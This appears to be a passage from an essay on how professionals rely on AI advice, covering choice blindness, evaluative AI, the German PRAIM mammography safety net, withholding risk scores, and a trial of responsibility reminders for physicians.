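People may be unable to report accurately where their reasons came from. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Researchers call this choice blindness.

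These people were sincere. They apparently looked at the photograph in their hand, saw something they liked and took that to be the reason for their choice. Similarly, a professional who uses AI advice might follow a diagnosis mainly because it is on the screen, then read the explanation and sincerely remember it as her reason for agreeing.

The comparison is limited because the physician did order the scan, whereas the people in the experiment were defending a face they had not chosen. She has also trained for years to justify her decisions, and she can still examine the patient. Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give reasons that did not guide a choice, but it does not establish whether, or how often, doctors or judges do this with AI explanations.

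A professional may not need the system to supply reasons for following its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. When the category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. If asked to explain a wrong rating, many of them could probably have pointed to a feature of the image that seemed to support it.

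A fluent written explanation could make this easier by providing both the feature and the argument. The same review calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people accept AI advice too readily, but found no study that tested this directly. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried about AI giving wrong answers with apparent certainty, and a consultant surgeon thought that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question it".

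Researchers could adapt the choice-blindness method to test professionals. They might ask physicians to write down their reasons for a diagnosis, then return the notes an hour later with one reason replaced by a sentence from the AI. If physicians defended the new sentence as readily as their own, they would be poor judges of which reasons had been theirs. Researchers would have to use fictional cases and tell the physicians about the swap before they left.

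### Evidence for and against

If a verdict with supporting reasons is too easy to accept, a program could leave out the verdict. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", in which the professional suggests a possible answer and the system sets out the evidence for and against it. If a doctor suggested that the breathless patient had a clot, the system might list recent surgery and a fast heart rate as evidence for it, and a fever and a cough that began three days ago, which fit pneumonia better, as evidence against it.

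The physician then has to decide which findings matter more and whether they justify a scan, so she cannot simply repeat the program's conclusion. If ownership depends on doing the work and knowing the case, this design should preserve more ownership than one that gives a verdict with reasons. None of the studies described here tested that prediction by asking professionals about ownership.

Listing alternatives is not enough to have this effect. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, some radiologists saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it far more often than radiologists who saw other formats did. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Perhaps the first diagnosis looked more convincing because it was ranked above four others. An unranked list, or one that also gave the evidence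 against each diagnosis, might have led radiologists to disagree more often.

The synthesis in Everett and colleagues' trial came closer to a balanced design because it included a critique of the evidence for each diagnosis. But it accompanied the AI's recommendations, so the trial cannot show the effect of presenting evidence without a recommendation.

Leaving out the verdict also has drawbacks. When the AI is usually right, professionals lose useful advice. In the trauma experiment, organised information alone did not significantly improve accuracy, although the researchers did not arrange it as arguments for and against. Reading arguments on both sides also takes time, which a Kentucky judge on the phone or a physician with a full waiting room may not have.

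Giving equal space to the evidence for and against a diagnosis can also mislead. If nine findings point to a clot and one weak finding points away from it, two columns of equal length make a clear case look doubtful. A language model asked for arguments on both sides will usually produce some for each, even if they are poor. The program could state how strongly each finding changes the likelihood of a clot, but that would come close to giving the physician a verdict again.

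The program still selects which evidence to show. If nobody has recorded the old football injury, the swollen calf will appear in the column for a clot, and nothing in the other column will explain it. The physician will learn about the injury only if she asks the patient.

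## Advice shown only on disagreement or uncertainty

A program that selects which evidence to show can also select when to show anything. This could save a professional's attention for the cases that need it and leave her to decide the rest alone. But she then has to work out what a blank screen means, which depends on the program's rule. The table shows three rules the emergency physician's blood-clot program could use.

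| Rule | When the physician sees something | What a blank screen means |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | She records "no clot" and the program's estimate is high, or the reverse | The program reached the same answer |
| Confidence | The estimate is below 2% or above 80%, whatever she thinks | The program is unsure |
| Referral | The program is unsure and asks her to decide | The program has settled the case itself |

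If a program shows advice only when its confidence is high, a physician who expects a warning whenever it disagrees with her will mistake a blank screen caused by low confidence for agreement. The screen may also be blank because a blood test is missing or the program has crashed.

The disagreement and confidence rules leave every decision with the physician. But under the referral rule, she makes no decision about the patients the program handles, and if it wrongly sends one home, she may not regard the error as hers at all.

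### The safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a system that combines the disagreement and confidence rules. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists making real screening decisions at 12 German sites. The researchers recorded how often the radiologists followed the alerts and how many cancers they found, but not how responsible they felt.

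Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. A radiologist who chose the AI-supported software read the images first without an alert. If she reported them as unsuspicious but the AI's score was above a high threshold, a "safety net" warning appeared. It marked the suspicious region and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion. If either radiologist considered the images suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

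At least one radiologist used the AI-supported software for 260,739 of the women. The table follows the safety net through that group.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's score passed the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist had reported the images as unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 | 48% |
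| The conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

The 204 cancers were about 12% of those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist could have noticed some.

Radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. This may be partly because the safety net interrupted fewer than one reading in 100, which made alert fatigue less likely. It may also be because accepting an alert committed the radiologist to little. It only sent the case to a conference, where half of the accepted cases ended without a recall.

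Nobody knew at the time whether radiologists had been right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women flagged in those alerts may have had cancers that appeared later, so the researchers planned two to three years of follow-up.

The software also showed a "normal" tag in the worklist, before a radiologist opened the case, if it rated the images highly unsuspicious. It did so for 59% of this group. For roughly 39%, it gave neither a tag nor an alert. A radiologist who called one of those mammograms normal and saw no alert might have assumed that the AI had also classified it as normal, although the AI had not rated the images unsuspicious enough for a tag.

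The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among those that the AI had classified as normal in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). But the counts are very small, the radiologists had chosen which software to use, and they recalled a slightly larger share of women whose examinations were classified as normal in the AI group than in the control group (1.2% compared with 1.1%).

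That choice of software also weakened the safety net. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI-supported software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. This turned off the safety net for the mammograms most likely to trigger it. In the control group, the AI's score passed the alert threshold for 3,140 examinations, but no radiologist saw an alert.

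After adjusting for these habits, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls. This comparison covers the tags and the safety net together, so it does not show the effect of the safety net alone.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen under a referral rule in which no radiologist reads the tagged mammograms. The reading workload would fall by 57%, and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged images would go undetected, and no radiologist would have decided to clear those women.

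A program can also refer a disagreement to someone other than the professional who made the original decision. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a system that served as an additional reader alongside two radiologists and flagged cases for arbitration. The original radiologists then do not have to reverse their own reports, but they no longer make the final decision.

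### Silence that looks like agreement

Suppose ten women in a screening group have cancer. The radiologist misses three of them, and the AI misses two of those three. An alert on disagreement can prompt the radiologist to look again at only one of the missed cancers. No alert appears for the other two because the radiologist and the AI agree, and the screen looks the same as it does when both are right.

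The blank screen should reassure the radiologist less than she may think. If the AI detects the seven cancers she found and one of the three she missed, it detects 80% of the cancers overall. But it alerts her to only a third of those she missed, because it tends to fail on the same difficult images. She therefore gets no alert for two of her missed cancers, rather than the 0.6 she might expect from the AI's overall detection rate.

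Real systems show a similar gap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54% of cancers overall but only 25% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings in women the programme had cleared. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the mammograms, so the comparison probably overstates how much radiologists and AI share weaknesses.

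Park and colleagues cite research in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. If advice appears only on disagreement, the radiologist sees no reasoning when the AI agrees with her, so she cannot check whether it overlooked the same shadow she did.

Some measures of reliance, such as the one in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), count only cases where the professional and the AI initially disagree. They would leave out the two women whose cancers both the radiologist and the AI missed, even though the lack of advice may have stopped the radiologist from looking again.

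Knowing there is a safety net could also change a radiologist's first judgment. She might read faster because she expects an alert to catch her mistakes, or report a doubtful image as normal to see whether an alert appears. PRAIM cannot show whether this happened, because it could measure reading times only in the AI group.

The software could replace the blank screen with a message such as "AI also found nothing" or "AI unsure". "AI unsure" would correct a misunderstanding, but "AI also found nothing" might reassure the radiologist even more in the two cases where both the radiologist and the AI are wrong. Researchers could test this by randomly showing either the message or a blank screen whenever the AI agrees, then asking radiologists how confident they are and whose judgment the report reflects.

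### When withholding a recommendation improves decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding a risk score can help someone who is too reluctant to decide against the advice. For someone who would have used the score perfectly, withholding it can only do harm, because it removes information. In their model, even a plain risk score can act as a recommendation, because a judge may treat a score just above her limit as an instruction to detain.

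One of their examples, with numbers added, shows the trade-off. A judge rates how worrying a defendant seems in court from 0 to 100, and an algorithm rates the defendant's record on the same scale. The two ratings are unrelated, every rating is equally common, and the defendant's true risk is the average of the two. Needless detention and mistaken release are equally bad, so the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%, that is, anyone whose ratings add up to more than 100.

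Suppose that a mistaken release feels twice as bad to her when the algorithm's rating is above 50. In those cases, she detains anyone whose risk is above a third. If the program withholds the rating, she assumes it is about 50, feels no extra penalty and detains anyone she rates above 50 herself. The table shows how many decisions differ from what the two ratings together would justify.

| Algorithm's rating | She should detain if her own rating is above | Wrong decisions per 100 defendants, rating shown | Wrong decisions per 100 defendants, rating withheld |
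|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 45 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| 55 | 45 | 33 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

For 200 defendants, half rated 45 and half rated 55, withholding the ratings reduces wrong decisions from 33 to 10. For 200 defendants rated 10 or 90, withholding the ratings increases wrong decisions from 10 to 80. The program should therefore withhold only ratings near the middle, which give the judge little information but still make her more likely to order detention.

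The benefit depends on the judge interpreting a missing rating correctly. If the program withheld mostly high ratings, she would learn that a blank screen meant danger, and releasing the defendant could feel as risky as overriding an explicit warning. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that withholding the rating may not remove the pressure in such cases.

Another reason to withhold advice is that people may already do better without it. In their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked 1,083 people recruited online to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and the algorithms had data on the applicant's personality type. A chart showed participants how the two together determined who was a good hire. All the engineering applicants were good hires, so participants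 needed help only with sales and communications applicants.

| Advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| The best guess for sales and communications applicants, shown for everyone | 81.6% |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 80.1% |

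Withholding some of the ordinary advice improved decisions. But the most accurate group received recommendations for every applicant, and these were designed for the roles that participants found hard to judge. Withholding some of these recommendations made no detectable difference. Withholding advice may be unnecessary if designers know where people need help, though they often don't know this.

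Complicated rules may also be hard to use. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered correctly. A professional who does not understand the rule for showing advice is unlikely to interpret the absence of advice correctly.

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive a rule for when to give advice, based on the mistakes people make without it. If hiring a bad applicant is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one, the program should recommend against hiring a type of applicant only if most of the applicants of that type whom people hire are bad. It should recommend hiring only if most of those they reject are good. Otherwise it should give no recommendation.

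The rule sometimes withholds the algorithm's best guess, as it does for one personality type in the experiment. Only about 40% of these applicants were good, so the algorithm alone would have rejected them all. But people working without advice chose fairly well among them, and 57% of those they hired were good. If they had obeyed a recommendation to reject everyone, they would have lost more good hires than bad ones. If people followed advice mainly when they would otherwise have been wrong, the program could give it more often.

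Withholding some advice may also make people rely more on the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Noti and Chen in which people relied more on a program's advice when it appeared only some of the time. This is useful if the advice shown is good, but it would make a wrong alert more dangerous.

The experiment measured accuracy, and its participants were not professionals making real hiring decisions. Withholding advice should leave a judge or recruiter to make more of the decision herself, but neither paper tested whether she would then feel more responsible for it.

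### Reminders of responsibility at the point of disagreement

A program can also show its advice every time but show a reminder only when there is a disagreement, as in one group of Liu and Wu's experiment with 96 physicians. The advice came from GPT-5.2, and the physicians' ten cases comprised five easy and five difficult ones.

Every group except the control group first read a statement about who was responsible, then saw prompts reinforcing it during the cases. In the "dynamic" group, prompts about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The article's text does not quote the prompts, so it is unclear whether physicians were urged to recheck the case or only told who would answer for a mistake.

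Physicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis. If the diagnosis matched the AI's, they moved straight to the next case. As with the safety net, nothing prompted physicians to recheck a diagnosis when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

| Responsibility message | Final diagnoses correct | Reported gap between confidence and accuracy | Average confidence the gap may imply |
|---|---|---|---|
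| None (control) | 59.2% | 0.150 | 74% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 | 79% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 | 88% |
| Dynamic, with cues at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 | 76% |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Accuracy before the AI's answer did not differ significantly between groups, so the advantage probably arose afterwards. The equal-responsibility group's lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

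Each group had only 24 physicians, so the 12.5-point difference amounts to about 30 of 240 diagnoses, and a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect. The article describes simple randomisation of 105 physicians, nine of whom were then excluded for failing attention checks. This would rarely leave exactly 24 people in each of the four groups, so the article may not fully describe how the groups were formed.

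The physicians also necessarily knew which responsibility message they had received, so those who saw reminders may have guessed that the study was about careful checking and behaved accordingly. Liu and Wu recorded their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor considered the risk of bias low but advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

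The figures for confidence need more caution. Liu and Wu rescaled confidence to a range of 0 to 1 and defined calibration as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The dynamic group's average was 0.040. If they calculated the difference case by case, scoring each diagnosis as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, that average is implausible because the group got 28% of its diagnoses wrong. Its members would have had to report almost no confidence in nearly every wrong diagnosis and complete confidence in nearly every right one.

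Averaging each physician's ten cases before taking the absolute difference would not fully solve the problem. A well-calibrated physician who expects to get seven cases right will often get six or eight, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1. The figure makes more sense if some physicians' overconfidence cancelled out others' underconfidence. It would then measure average overconfidence, and adding it to the accuracy figure gives the confidence levels in the table's last column.

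On that reading, the dynamic group was hardly more confident than the control group, and its better calibration comes mostly from its higher accuracy. The equal-responsibility group would have been both the most confident and the least accurate. That fits Liu and Wu's suggestion that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, though they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

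They did ask physicians how much credit they took for the diagnoses. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and dynamic groups took less credit than those in the other two groups, and found the work less demanding and the collaboration more effective. The physicians who took less credit had also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's answer, so they may have been accurately reporting where the diagnoses came from. As with the car-price estimates, taking less credit doesn't necessarily mean feeling less responsible.
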